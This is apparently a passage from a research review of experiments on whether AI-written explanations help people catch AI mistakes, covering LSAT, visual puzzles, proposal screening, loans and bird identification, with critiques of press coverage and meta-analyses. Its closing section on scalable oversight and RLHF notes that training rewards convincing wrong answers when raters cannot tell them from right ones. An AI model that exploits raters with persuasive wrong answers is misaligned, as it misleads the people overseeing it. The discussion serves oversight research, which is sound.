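In this experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four answer choices, describing the choice and how it related to the question, and to give its confidence in each. They showed this text to participants unedited. Because the explanations were not written to defend the recommendation, they could expose an error in it, and they covered the correct choice even when ChatGPT-5 had recommended another.

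The question about restaurants and green stickers shows how this might help. The AI wrongly recommends the answer that some restaurants passed the inspection without displaying a sticker. Its comment on the correct choice might be that a restaurant could display a sticker for some other reason, so the sticker would not prove it had passed. That comment accurately describes the flaw in the argument, and an explanation of the recommended answer alone would not include it. A reader who compares the comments on all four choices could recognise the right answer even though the AI preferred a different one.

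Cohen and colleagues describe the explanations from 2021 as written rationales shown with the prediction. When the recommendation was wrong, the rationale was one of the polished arguments for wrong choices from the 2021 study. These explanations raised acceptance of right recommendations by only 6 points and recovery by 9, and both differences could be due to chance.

We can't yet conclude that comments on every choice work better than an argument for one, because the two kinds of explanation also had different authors, and the language model's comments may have been clearer. Participants rated them higher for clarity (4.40 on a five-point scale, against 3.70 for the explanations from 2021). The choice of questions could matter too, because the researchers searched for ones that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, and its comments on those may have been unusually confused. Counting how many of its comments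 on wrong answers pointed towards the correct choice would help to separate these possibilities.

### Visual puzzles

The same paper reports two experiments with RAVEN matrices, grids of shapes with one panel missing. To solve one, a person works out the rules behind the grid and picks the missing panel from eight options.

In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the images most influenced a specialised image model. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

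In 206 of the cases, the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong in these cases, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. There were too few people to rule out a small benefit or harm from the explanations.

The other experiment resembled the one on LSAT questions, with 20 people in each of five groups. People who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with an AI's recommendation solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding Claude's written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option made no significant difference to how many puzzles people solved. With the written explanation, people accepted 84.2% of right recommendations but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest share in the four groups. With probabilities, they accepted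 75.8% of right recommendations and corrected 37.5% of wrong ones.

The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each display, pairing the written explanations with Claude's answers and the probabilities with the image model's answers. The four wrong recommendations may therefore have been harder to correct in one group than in the other, regardless of the display. This could account for some of the seemingly large difference between the displays.

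The researchers calculated what accuracy would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability exceeded the next by more than 10 percentage points, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that the same people achieved by deciding for themselves. The probabilities could therefore have improved people's decisions, but many people didn't use them in this way.

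### Why the results differ

Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single form of support works best for every task. In the earlier version of their paper, they attribute the contrast between their two tasks to the effort of translating words into shapes. An explanation of an argument is in words, like the argument itself, but people have to match a description of a visual rule to the grid.

The models also got different instructions. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain, in three or four lines, the choice it thought best, which produces a one-sided explanation. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 about every choice. Written explanations might have worked poorly on the puzzles because they described only one option, rather than because people had to translate them into shapes. The experiments can't separate these causes, since no group saw comments on all eight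 panels of a puzzle or an argument by ChatGPT-5 for a single LSAT answer.

The instructions could also explain part of the difference between the LSAT questions and the science problems. On the science problems, the researchers told the model to justify the answer, so a one-sided explanation had to support a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the two-sided explanation, which was more like ChatGPT-5's comments. But that explanation gave general reasons for doubt and didn't assess each alternative, and some of the problems asked for a number and had no alternatives to assess.

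How hard the answers were to check probably mattered too. An LSAT question contains a short passage in plain English, so a reader can check a sentence about an answer choice against the passage. Checking a step in an integral takes training that most participants in the May experiment lacked. The researchers designed it that way to imitate situations where people can't verify the solution. Fok and Weld would expect explanations to do little there, and to do more on the LSAT if comments on each choice make checking easier than solving.

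The tasks also required different decisions. People judging a science answer only had to say whether it was correct, while people answering an LSAT question had to pick one of four choices. A comment that identifies the right LSAT choice helps people both reject the AI's answer and find a better one. On the science problems, a person who suspected an error didn't need to know the right answer.

Despite these differences, both experiments found that language model explanations made people accept right answers more often, by 14 points for the one-sided explanations of science problems and by 27 points on the LSAT. Their results differ on wrong answers, for which they have the least evidence, with about 100 judgments per group on the science problems and 80 per group on the LSAT. With so few judgments, chance could also have produced some of the difference.

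## Screening innovation proposals: explanations for rejection

The LSAT and science questions had correct answers, so the researchers knew which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Organisations also use AI for decisions that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as which early-stage ideas deserve a closer look. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied one such decision with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social ventures. Written explanations made people more willing to reject proposals, mostly on matters of opinion. Press reports in 2026 presented the study as evidence that explanations make people worse at judging ideas, which is a broader claim than the paper's figures support.

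### The evaluators and their task

MIT Solve receives more applications than its outside judges can read, so its staff first remove roughly half. In 2024, 228 people did this first screening on 48 of the 531 applications to a competition on fair access to health care. They made 3,002 decisions, some with no recommendation, some with a recommendation alone, and some with a recommendation and a written explanation. Each proposal received about 21 decisions under each of these three conditions, and each person worked under two of them. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal, and nobody earned more for better decisions.

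About two-thirds of the participants were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. The other 72, whom Lane and colleagues class as experts, were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. Wright (2026) nevertheless calls the participants experienced evaluators in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. The recommendations and explanations affected experts and non-experts in much the same way, except that non-experts accounted for most of the rise in agreement when an explanation supported passing a proposal.

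The recommendations came from GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. It assessed each proposal against MIT Solve's five criteria, using a separate prompt for each:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The idea has reached at least the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the competition's question.
4. It relies on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

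MIT Solve's screeners regard the second, third and fourth criteria as factual and the first and last as matters of judgement. A proposal had to meet all five to pass.

The prompts included examples of proposals that had passed or failed the previous year. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote a rationale of around 200 words and estimated the percentage likelihood that the proposal met it. Lane and colleagues treated anything below 75% as a failure, because the organisers wanted to remove more than half of the applications. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and note that the same prompt can produce a different percentage on another run. At this threshold, GPT-4 passed 20 proposals and rejected 28.

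The evaluators had little time to check the rationales. Reading five rationales of 200 words would take about four minutes, which is longer than the countdown allowed for the whole decision. The group without recommendations also had some AI help, since everyone could open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

### Agreement with rejections

Evaluators who saw no recommendation made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54% of cases, which is the baseline. Agreement was 73% among those who saw only the recommendation and 75% among those who also saw the explanation. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the technology company Okoone, gives 67% as the rate at which evaluators accepted GPT-4's recommendations, but that average includes people who never saw a recommendation.

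On these totals, the explanation added only 2 points to agreement, but the effect looks quite different when the decisions are divided by what GPT-4 recommended. The first three columns of figures below show how often evaluators agreed with GPT-4, and the last two show how many points the explanation added beyond the recommendation alone. The final column accounts for some evaluators being more lenient than others.

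| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation | Added by explanation | Added, allowing for differences between evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% | 0 | +3 |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% | −3 | +5 |
| Reject on a criterion of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% | +12 | +12 |

The 12-point rise for rejections based on judgement is statistically significant (p = .006) and nearly the same in both analyses. It is the study's best evidence that explanations persuade people.

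The contrast with the other rows is less certain. Lane and colleagues report that explanations made no difference to factual rejections, but the estimate varies from −3 to +5 points depending on the analysis, and they don't directly test whether the effect was larger for judgement than for facts. Going by the agreement rates, the rejections on judgement also involved only about 17 proposals, so a few especially convincing rationales could account for much of the effect.

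### Why rejections moved more than passes

Fok and Weld's argument would predict a difference between questions of fact and questions of judgement. An evaluator who doubts GPT-4's claim that a venture has no prototype can look for one in the application. But nothing in the application can settle whether the proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent case against it may be the most definite guidance the evaluator has.

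Another reason is that GPT-4 was much stricter than the people it advised. Evaluators without recommendations passed 68% of proposals, while GPT-4 passed 42%. By a rough calculation from the agreement rates, about four in five of their disagreements were over proposals that evaluators would have passed and GPT-4 rejected. Anything that moved people closer to GPT-4 would therefore mostly add rejections. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation already agreed with 88% of GPT-4's passes, so explanations had little room to increase that agreement. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch in strictness probably influenced how people used the advice. With a lenient AI and strict evaluators, explanations might have led to more passes instead.

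According to Okoone, the researchers also point to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good. Rejecting an idea keeps things as they are and commits no money, so it can feel safer when the evidence is weak. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of negativity bias from that of GPT-4's strictness. Doing so would require an AI that accepted ideas people would reject as often as it rejected ideas they would accept.

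Wright quotes the newest version of the paper as saying that explanations work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The 2025 paper's evidence for this is mouse-click counts, which the researchers recorded for three of the four groups of participants. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds and explained why, people who clicked about 2.7 times as much had 33% higher odds of overruling it and passing the proposal. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on judgement without explaining why, the same increase in clicks went with 19% lower odds of passing it.

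Lane and colleagues suggest that people without an explanation had to examine the proposal to see why GPT-4 recommended rejecting it, while people with one could skip this. But the evaluators chose how much to click, and someone who already doubts a recommendation may click more to find reasons to overrule it. The researchers found no difference in decision time between the conditions, and so no sign that explanations made people hurry.

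### What counts as a wrong rejection

Agreement rates alone can't show whether the extra rejections were mistakes. If GPT-4 was right that these proposals were weak, the explanations helped people see it. To call a rejection wrong, the researchers needed a separate judgement of the proposals, and the answer differs between versions of the study.

- In the 2025 working paper, outside judges rated the quality of the proposals. Evaluators who saw only the recommendation chose better-rated proposals than either of the other groups.
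- The later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with recommendations did better than unaided evaluators, and that explanations brought no further improvement.
- In the newest version, as Wright describes it, recommendations alone improved decisions and recommendations with explanations did not. The standard was an independent panel, which according to Okoone consisted of four experts.

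All versions report that adding explanations didn't lead to better choices, but they differ on whether explanations made the choices worse. The claim that good proposals were lost has also become firmer. The conference version says only that explanations "may" increase the rejection of unconventional ideas with high potential. Wright reports that in the newest version, explanations led people to follow the AI's rejections so often that they were "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning proposals that evaluators turned down but the panel would have advanced. Okoone adds that explanations also reduced the opposite error, advancing proposals the panel would have rejected. Neither account gives the size of the changes or how often the four experts agreed.

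If explanations simply made people stricter, we would expect them to reject more good proposals and pass fewer weak ones. Whether that raises or lowers accuracy depends on how many of the affected proposals the panel judged good.

Whether the explanations helped or harmed accuracy on the 17 or so proposals that GPT-4 rejected on judgement could depend on how strict the panel was. Suppose the explanations made people 12 points more likely to reject each of these proposals. Accuracy on them would then rise by about 5 points if the panel agreed with GPT-4 on 12 of the 17, fall by about 5 points if it agreed on only 5, and hardly change if it split almost evenly.

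The results are consistent with the panel having been divided on these proposals. Recommendations alone moved people towards GPT-4's decisions on all three kinds of proposal and improved their own, so GPT-4 must have been right more often than not where it changed their minds. Explanations moved people further only on the rejections based on judgement, and the improvement in decisions disappeared. That could happen if the panel disagreed with GPT-4 on at least half of those rejections. This is an inference, and the panel's verdict on each proposal would show whether it is right.

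Human experts may also be too lenient to serve as the standard. Without recommendations, evaluators passed 76% of the proposals that GPT-4 rejected on judgement. If the experts on the panel are as lenient, they will count many of GPT-4's rejections as wrong, even though MIT Solve wanted a stricter screen. The organisers had room for only about half of the applications. Evaluators passed 68% unaided, 62% with recommendations, and 57% with both recommendations and explanations, so adding explanations brought the pass rate closest to the target.

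Later events can sometimes provide a better standard. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a forecasting contest about 30 new ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which of two ventures would raise more money. The researchers scored the predictions by how much each venture went on to raise, so nobody's opinion of the ideas affected the scoring. But money raised measures what backers liked, and a good health project for poor patients might raise very little.

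The contest also worked only because every venture ran its campaign regardless of the forecasts. In real screening, an outside judge can still catch a weak proposal that passes, but a good proposal that is rejected usually gets no second look, so nobody finds out what it would have achieved. An organisation that learned only from the proposals it advanced would see the quality of its shortlist but not the good ideas it had rejected.

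### The same agreement, twice as many lost proposals

In screening, the overreliance rate combines two mistakes. People can follow a wrong recommendation to reject, which loses a good proposal, or a wrong recommendation to pass, which lets a weak one through. The combined rate can stay the same while one mistake becomes much more common and the other less so.

Suppose an AI screens 100 proposals, half of them good. It judges 80 correctly, rejects 10 good ones and passes 10 weak ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose people accept all 80 correct recommendations.

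| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals rejected on the AI's advice | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Weak proposals passed on the AI's advice | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 60% |
| Overall agreement with the AI | 92% | 92% |
| Team accuracy | 88% | 88% |

All the summary figures are the same with and without explanations, but the explanations double the number of good proposals lost. If losing a good proposal is weighted five times as heavily as reading a weak one, the weighted total of errors rises from 28 to 44. A bank screening payments for fraud might weight the errors the other way round and prefer the version with explanations.

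MIT Solve's usual procedure would make this kind of error harder to correct. Two people screen each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree, so two rejections are final. At the rates in the experiment, if GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on judgement, two unaided screeners would both reject it at least 6% of the time. The figure would be at least 19% if both saw GPT-4's recommendation, and at least 31% if both also saw its explanation. These are minimums because some proposals are easier to reject than others, which makes matching decisions more common. A second screener is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes when both have read the same argument.

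Most errors in the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were also of one type, false diagnoses. A false diagnosis does different harm from a missed one, just as rejecting a good proposal does different harm from spending time reading a weak one. An experiment on such decisions therefore needs enough wrong recommendations of each type to report the two error rates separately. Lane and colleagues used 48 proposals, with 20 passes and 28 rejections, and only some of each could have been wrong.

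## Which design choices exposed the overreliance

The screening study could measure how often explanations made people agree with the AI, but not how often they made people agree with its mistakes. Other experiments also had gaps, which are easier to see side by side.

The loans row in the table below comes from a pilot study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 121 people whether they would lend money to each of 12 applicants. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw the profit or loss that the model predicted for each choice, and a third saw how much weight the model gave to each fact about a loan.

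The last two columns give the change when people also saw an explanation supporting the recommended answer. Changes are in percentage points of acceptance unless the cell names another measure.

| Task | AI right | Comparison group saw | Wrong items per person | Change for right recommendations | Change for wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and book reviews | 84% | Recommendation and confidence | 8 of 50 | Up for beer, untested | Up for beer, down for books, untested |
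| LSAT questions, 2021 | 65% | Recommendation and confidence | 7 of 20 | Accuracy up, untested | Accuracy down, untested |
| Antidepressants (feature list) | 67% | Recommendation | 4 of 12, one per display | Score +0.003 | Score −0.036 |
| Chest X-rays | Varied by model | Recommendation | 3 of 6 from a biased model | Accuracy +1.5 (standard model) | Accuracy +2.3 (biased model) |
| Meals | 75% | No AI | 3 of 12 | No comparison | No comparison |
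| Hard mazes | 80% | Recommendation | 3 of 15 | Not reported | Odds 5.7 times lower |
| Factual claims | 78% | Wikipedia passages, no verdict | 4 or 5 of 20 | +8 | +19 |
| Factual questions | 50% | Recommendation | 4 of 8 | +9 | +7 |
| Used cars | 75% | Recommendation | About 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Loans (predicted profit) | 67% | Recommendation | 4 of 12 | +4 | +9 |
| Science problems (one-sided) | 50% | Recommendation | 4 of 8 | +14 | +4 |
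| LSAT questions, 2026 | 60% | Recommendation | 4 of 10 | +27 | Corrected to the right answer +20 |
| Innovation proposals | No agreed answer | Recommendation | Unknown | Unknown | Agreement with rejections on judgement +12 |

### Three findings that summaries merge

People often summarise this research by saying that explanations cause overreliance. That summary merges three different findings.

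- Explanations raised overreliance. The best evidence comes from the factual questions, where acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than the margin of error. Casolin and colleagues also found more reliance on wrong advice when explanations included similar examples. The innovation proposals belong here only if the expert panel was right that the extra rejections were mistakes.
- Explanations failed to reduce overreliance. This covers the reviews, the 2021 LSAT questions, the antidepressants, the X-rays, the used cars, the loans and the science problems. Most of the estimates lean towards more overreliance, while those for X-rays and book reviews lean towards less. The researchers either didn't test the difference or couldn't distinguish it from chance.
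- Nobody compared explained advice with unexplained advice. This is true of the meals, the factual claims and the simulated intensive care ward.

Two experiments fit none of these descriptions. In one, highlighted paths reduced overreliance on hard mazes. In the other, ChatGPT-5's comments on every answer choice probably helped people correct its mistakes on the LSAT.

The distinction matters when deciding whether to show explanations. If explanations raise overreliance, removing them should prevent some errors. If they only fail to reduce it, removing them mostly saves reading time. If a study tested people only with explanations, they might have accepted just as many wrong recommendations without them. Jackson and colleagues count the antidepressant study as a case of raised overreliance, although it showed only that explanations failed to reduce it.

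### AI accuracy close to human accuracy

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's so that the team would have room to beat both. Pooled evidence supports their reasoning. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, each the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Where people alone were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54.

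One experiment used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone did better than people working with it. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

This evidence concerns whether a team can outperform its members, not whether explanations raise overreliance. The clearest rise in overreliance came from factual questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided. The AI was right exactly half the time, which helped expose the overreliance because agreeing with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, could not raise accuracy.

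An AI that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic. The participants didn't know how often it was wrong, so they may have accepted its answers more often than people who had used such an AI for a week would have.

### Results split by whether the AI was right

The loan results show that overall accuracy can hide differences in overreliance. People were right 65.9% of the time with the recommendation alone, 65.5% with the predicted profits and 66.9% with the feature weights. In the same order, they accepted wrong recommendations 62.0%, 70.9% and 62.5% of the time and, calculating from these figures, right ones about 80%, 84% and 82% of the time. The predicted profits seem to have reduced the gap between acceptance of right and wrong recommendations from about 18 points to 13, although the p-value for the rise in overreliance was .14.

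Splitting the results by whether the AI's answer was right can also weaken a claim about overreliance. On the science problems, for example, the reasoning traces raised acceptance only of right answers.

Sometimes the results also need to be split by what the AI recommended. When the model advised against a loan and showed a predicted loss, people followed it 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the same kind of advice without an explanation. Predicted gains had no such effect. Jakubik and colleagues expected this because people tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, but the difference across the three displays was only marginally significant (p = .08). Explanations in the proposal screening also moved people mainly towards rejecting proposals.

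### A recommendation-only condition

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with three settings: no AI, the AI's predictions alone, and the predictions with explanations. The predictions-only setting showed that the predictions tended to help people and that the explanations added no specific benefit.

Wrong advice can also do harm on its own. Without an explanation, it lowered psychiatrists' scores by more than half as much as it did with a feature list.

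None of the experiments justifies leaving out the group that gets the AI's recommendation without an explanation, but what this group saw varied. People judging reviews also saw a confidence score, while people judging loans saw only the recommendation. An explanation may improve on a bare recommendation but add nothing to a good confidence score, so the two comparisons can give different results without contradicting each other.

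### Enough wrong items

A study needs enough decisions about wrong recommendations and enough different wrong recommendations. The experiment on factual questions collected about 616 decisions on wrong answers with an explanation and 616 without one, spread over 12 questions. The beer review experiment collected more decisions per group, but all were about the same eight reviews.

The loan study was weak because each group had only about 40 people and everyone judged the same four loans with wrong recommendations. The spread of individual scores implies that the 9-point rise in overreliance has a margin of error of about 10 points.

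Hard mazes are an exception, because three wrong recommendations per person were enough to show a clear effect. The effect was several times larger than any in the studies of written arguments, and the researchers reproduced it with new participants. A small study can detect a display that makes errors obvious, but it can't show that a display is harmless, since the rises in overreliance in other experiments were mostly below 10 points.

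Researchers usually have to select cases to get enough mistakes from an accurate AI. The lending model was right 85% of the time, but Jakubik and colleagues chose loans so that it was wrong on a third of them.

### Explanations that argue for the answer given

The two explanations in the loan study differed in whether they supported the recommendation. The model recommended whichever choice had the better predicted outcome, so the predicted profits always supported its advice, even when the advice was wrong. The feature weights described the model as a whole and were the same for every loan, so they gave no particular reason to accept or reject any recommendation. Overreliance was 9 points higher with the predicted profits than with the recommendation alone, and almost unchanged with the feature weights.

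The results on science problems support the same conclusion, since people accepted fewer wrong answers with a two-sided explanation than with a one-sided one. The results on factual questions, whose explanations ChatGPT wrote to defend a given answer, also support it.

An explanation that argues for the AI's answer seems to be a problem mainly when the reader can't see what is wrong with the argument. In the mazes, a highlighted path supported only the recommended exit but still reduced overreliance. In the beer reviews, highlights for both sides did not improve accuracy.

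### Errors that show in the explanation

People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation exposed the mistake, as the illegal maze paths and ChatGPT's self-contradictions did. The predicted profit on a bad loan, by contrast, gives no sign that the prediction is wrong.

But visible errors didn't always help. The clinicians may not have recognised the irrelevant highlights on the X-rays as mistakes, and the people choosing meals probably didn't compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. So participants have to be able to recognise an error, and they need a reason to check.

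This choice also determines what a null result means. For example, the doctors in the simulated intensive care ward seem to have gained nothing from the explanations, but the explanations were identical for safe and unsafe doses.

### Verification cost

The maze study is the best test of how the effort of checking affects overreliance because it came closest to changing that effort while keeping the evidence constant. Participants saw the same route as either a highlighted path or a list of directions, and only the highlighted path reduced overreliance. One weakness is that the researchers recruited the group with directions later.

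The results on the factual questions are consistent with this. People who opened a source accepted fewer wrong answers, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

Easy checking was not enough in the meal experiment, and it did not clearly help the undergraduates who checked a language model's mathematics. In both cases people may have seen no need to check, because they trusted the AI or could judge the answer without the working. Most of these studies did not measure how much effort checking took, so these explanations are guesses.

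### Advice before or after a first judgment

Trainee teachers copied far fewer wrong recommendations when they made their own decision first, and the designs that interrupted people choosing meals also reduced overreliance. Overreliance may therefore be lower in a study that has people judge first than in ordinary use of the same AI, where they see its answer immediately. The studies of reviews, loans and factual questions also showed the advice immediately, so they were more likely to expose overreliance.

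Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't prevent overreliance in people who know very little about the task. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people, most with some knowledge of birds, to name the species in 12 photographs. Participants answered alone and then saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The AI was right half the time.

The 53 people who did worst on a preliminary test named 6% to 8% of the birds correctly by themselves. With the AI, they were right 43% to 46% of the time, so they must have followed most of its correct suggestions. Their first answers gave them little reason to question it. The other 83 people, whom the researchers class as experts, went from 46–48% alone to 55–57% with the AI. This group, whose accuracy alone was close to the AI's, achieved complementary performance.

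### Varying the explanation separately from the recommendation

Because the maze experiment always paired wrong recommendations with invalid paths, it can't show how people respond to a right answer with bad reasons or a wrong answer with reasons that look sound. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) sorts 26 earlier studies by whether the advice and the explanations were correct. Only five included incorrect explanations, and only two of those paired them with both right and wrong advice.

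The bird study varied whether the AI's suggestion was right separately from whether its explanation was correct. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations. Some people read a short description of the bird's features, and others saw the three photographs that the AI ranked as most similar.

An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. For example, if the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, three photographs of orange-crowned warblers would count as a correct explanation. Photographs of Tennessee warblers would count as incorrect, even though they showed the bird's actual species.

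The clearest result came from experts who had named a bird correctly before the AI suggested the wrong species. They kept their own answer 29% of the time when all the photographs matched the AI's suggestion, and 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match (p < .001). Each figure probably rests on about 60 decisions, because experts could name fewer than half of the birds unaided. With written descriptions, they kept their answer more often when the descriptions matched the AI's suggestion, by 9 percentage points.

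Incorrect photographs, which didn't match the AI's suggestion, also made non-experts 26 points less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Incorrect descriptions made them 3 points less likely to switch. So photographs that agreed with the AI made people more likely to follow it whether or not it was right. People couldn't use this agreement to judge the answer, because the researchers had made correct explanations equally common for right and wrong suggestions.

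This suggests that results depend heavily on how explanations are paired with recommendations. Experts would have kept their right answers 57% of the time if every wrong suggestion had come with photographs that didn't match, compared with 29% if all the photographs had matched. A researcher could make the same kind of explanation look about twice as protective by choosing the pairing.

The paper's abstract also says that imperfect explanations affected team performance, but in the regression, the correctness of the explanation had no significant effect on team accuracy, and only expertise had a direct one. Non-experts scored lower with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (37% against 49% with photographs, and 43% against 49% with descriptions). They could rarely name the bird themselves, so they had almost nothing to gain by rejecting the AI's answer, and anything that made them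 agree more would raise their scores. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations raised overreliance.

#### Learning from wrong explanations

*Don't Be Fooled* examines what happens after people stop using the AI. Its 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They judged six buildings alone, then 12 under one of four conditions, then another six alone. The AI's advice was always right, but some of the explanations were wrong. GPT-4o wrote these wrong explanations, which described visible features of the building but attributed them to the wrong style.

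In the table, the first column of scores follows from the final score and the change that the paper reports.

| Group (40 people each) | Alone, before | Middle stage | Alone, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Recommendation only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

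Spitzer and colleagues conclude in the abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the scores don't establish this. People who had read wrong explanations scored 2 points lower than people who had seen only the recommendation (p = .36), and 12 points higher than people who had worked without AI throughout. They scored 9 points lower than people who had read correct explanations, a marginally significant difference (p = .085), but they had already been almost 7 points behind that group before the AI gave any help.

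The claim depends largely on how far scores fell once the AI was removed. They fell more for people who had seen wrong explanations than for people who never had AI help, but they fell by nearly the same amount for people who had seen only the recommendation. People who have just been given the right answers to 12 questions will usually do worse without that help.

There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected understanding. Participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. People with wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who saw only the recommendation (p = .046 after correcting for multiple comparisons). They did not score significantly lower than people without AI (57.2%).

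While the AI was available, people given wrong explanations were also less accurate than people given correct ones. Since the AI's advice was always right, they must have rejected more of it, which is underreliance. The bird study included wrong recommendations but lacked this experiment's recommendation-only group.

### What the pooled evidence says about explanations

Pooling results in a meta-analysis should help with experiments as small as these. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with explained advice than without help, but found no effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) similarly found that explained advice improved performance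 on classification tasks but that the explanations were not the main reason. The size of the effect depended on the studies' risk of bias. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 4,589 participants and compares explained advice with unaided decisions, so it measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (effect size 0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggest that the field should pay less attention to them.

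That advice goes further than the evidence. The analysis compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Papers had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the team, but they didn't need a group that saw the AI's recommendations without explanations. The analysis measured overall performance, which can hide a rise in overreliance. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that explanations work differently with different kinds of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

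In a larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and, in the 171 cases where the researchers could make the comparison, worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (by 0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

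This doesn't show that explanations helped people judge the advice. Teams gained most over people alone when the AI outperformed people, and in those cases anything that makes people agree with the AI more will raise their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, warn that other features of the experiments could explain the association, and did not correct for the number of features they tested. They also excluded experiments with a simulated AI, which leaves out designs like the maze and meal experiments, where researchers controlled which recommendations were wrong.

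None of these analyses pooled overreliance itself. A rough estimate is possible from four experiments in the table at the start of this section (the factual questions, the used cars, the loans and the science problems), which report acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations both with and without a supporting explanation. In an average that gives more weight to the more precise results, explanations raised acceptance by about 6 points for both wrong recommendations (margin of error about 4) and right ones (margin of error about 3).

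On these figures, explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the calculation treats every decision as independent, which makes the margins of error too narrow. The factual questions supply about 60% of the weight for wrong recommendations. Without them, acceptance still rises by 5 or 6 points, but the margin of error is 6. The average also leaves out the hard mazes and the 2026 LSAT questions, where explanations helped most, because the papers on those experiments don't report acceptance in this form.

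## How to build a study of checkability

Most of the experiments so far tested whether an explanation improved people's decisions. To measure checkability, researchers have to show people the same right and wrong answers in several forms and see which form best helps them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, need such measurements because people may soon have to judge answers they could never have produced. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests on four games in which every method of supervision worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

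Human judgments also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards responses with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, the training will reward both.

### Training on human approval

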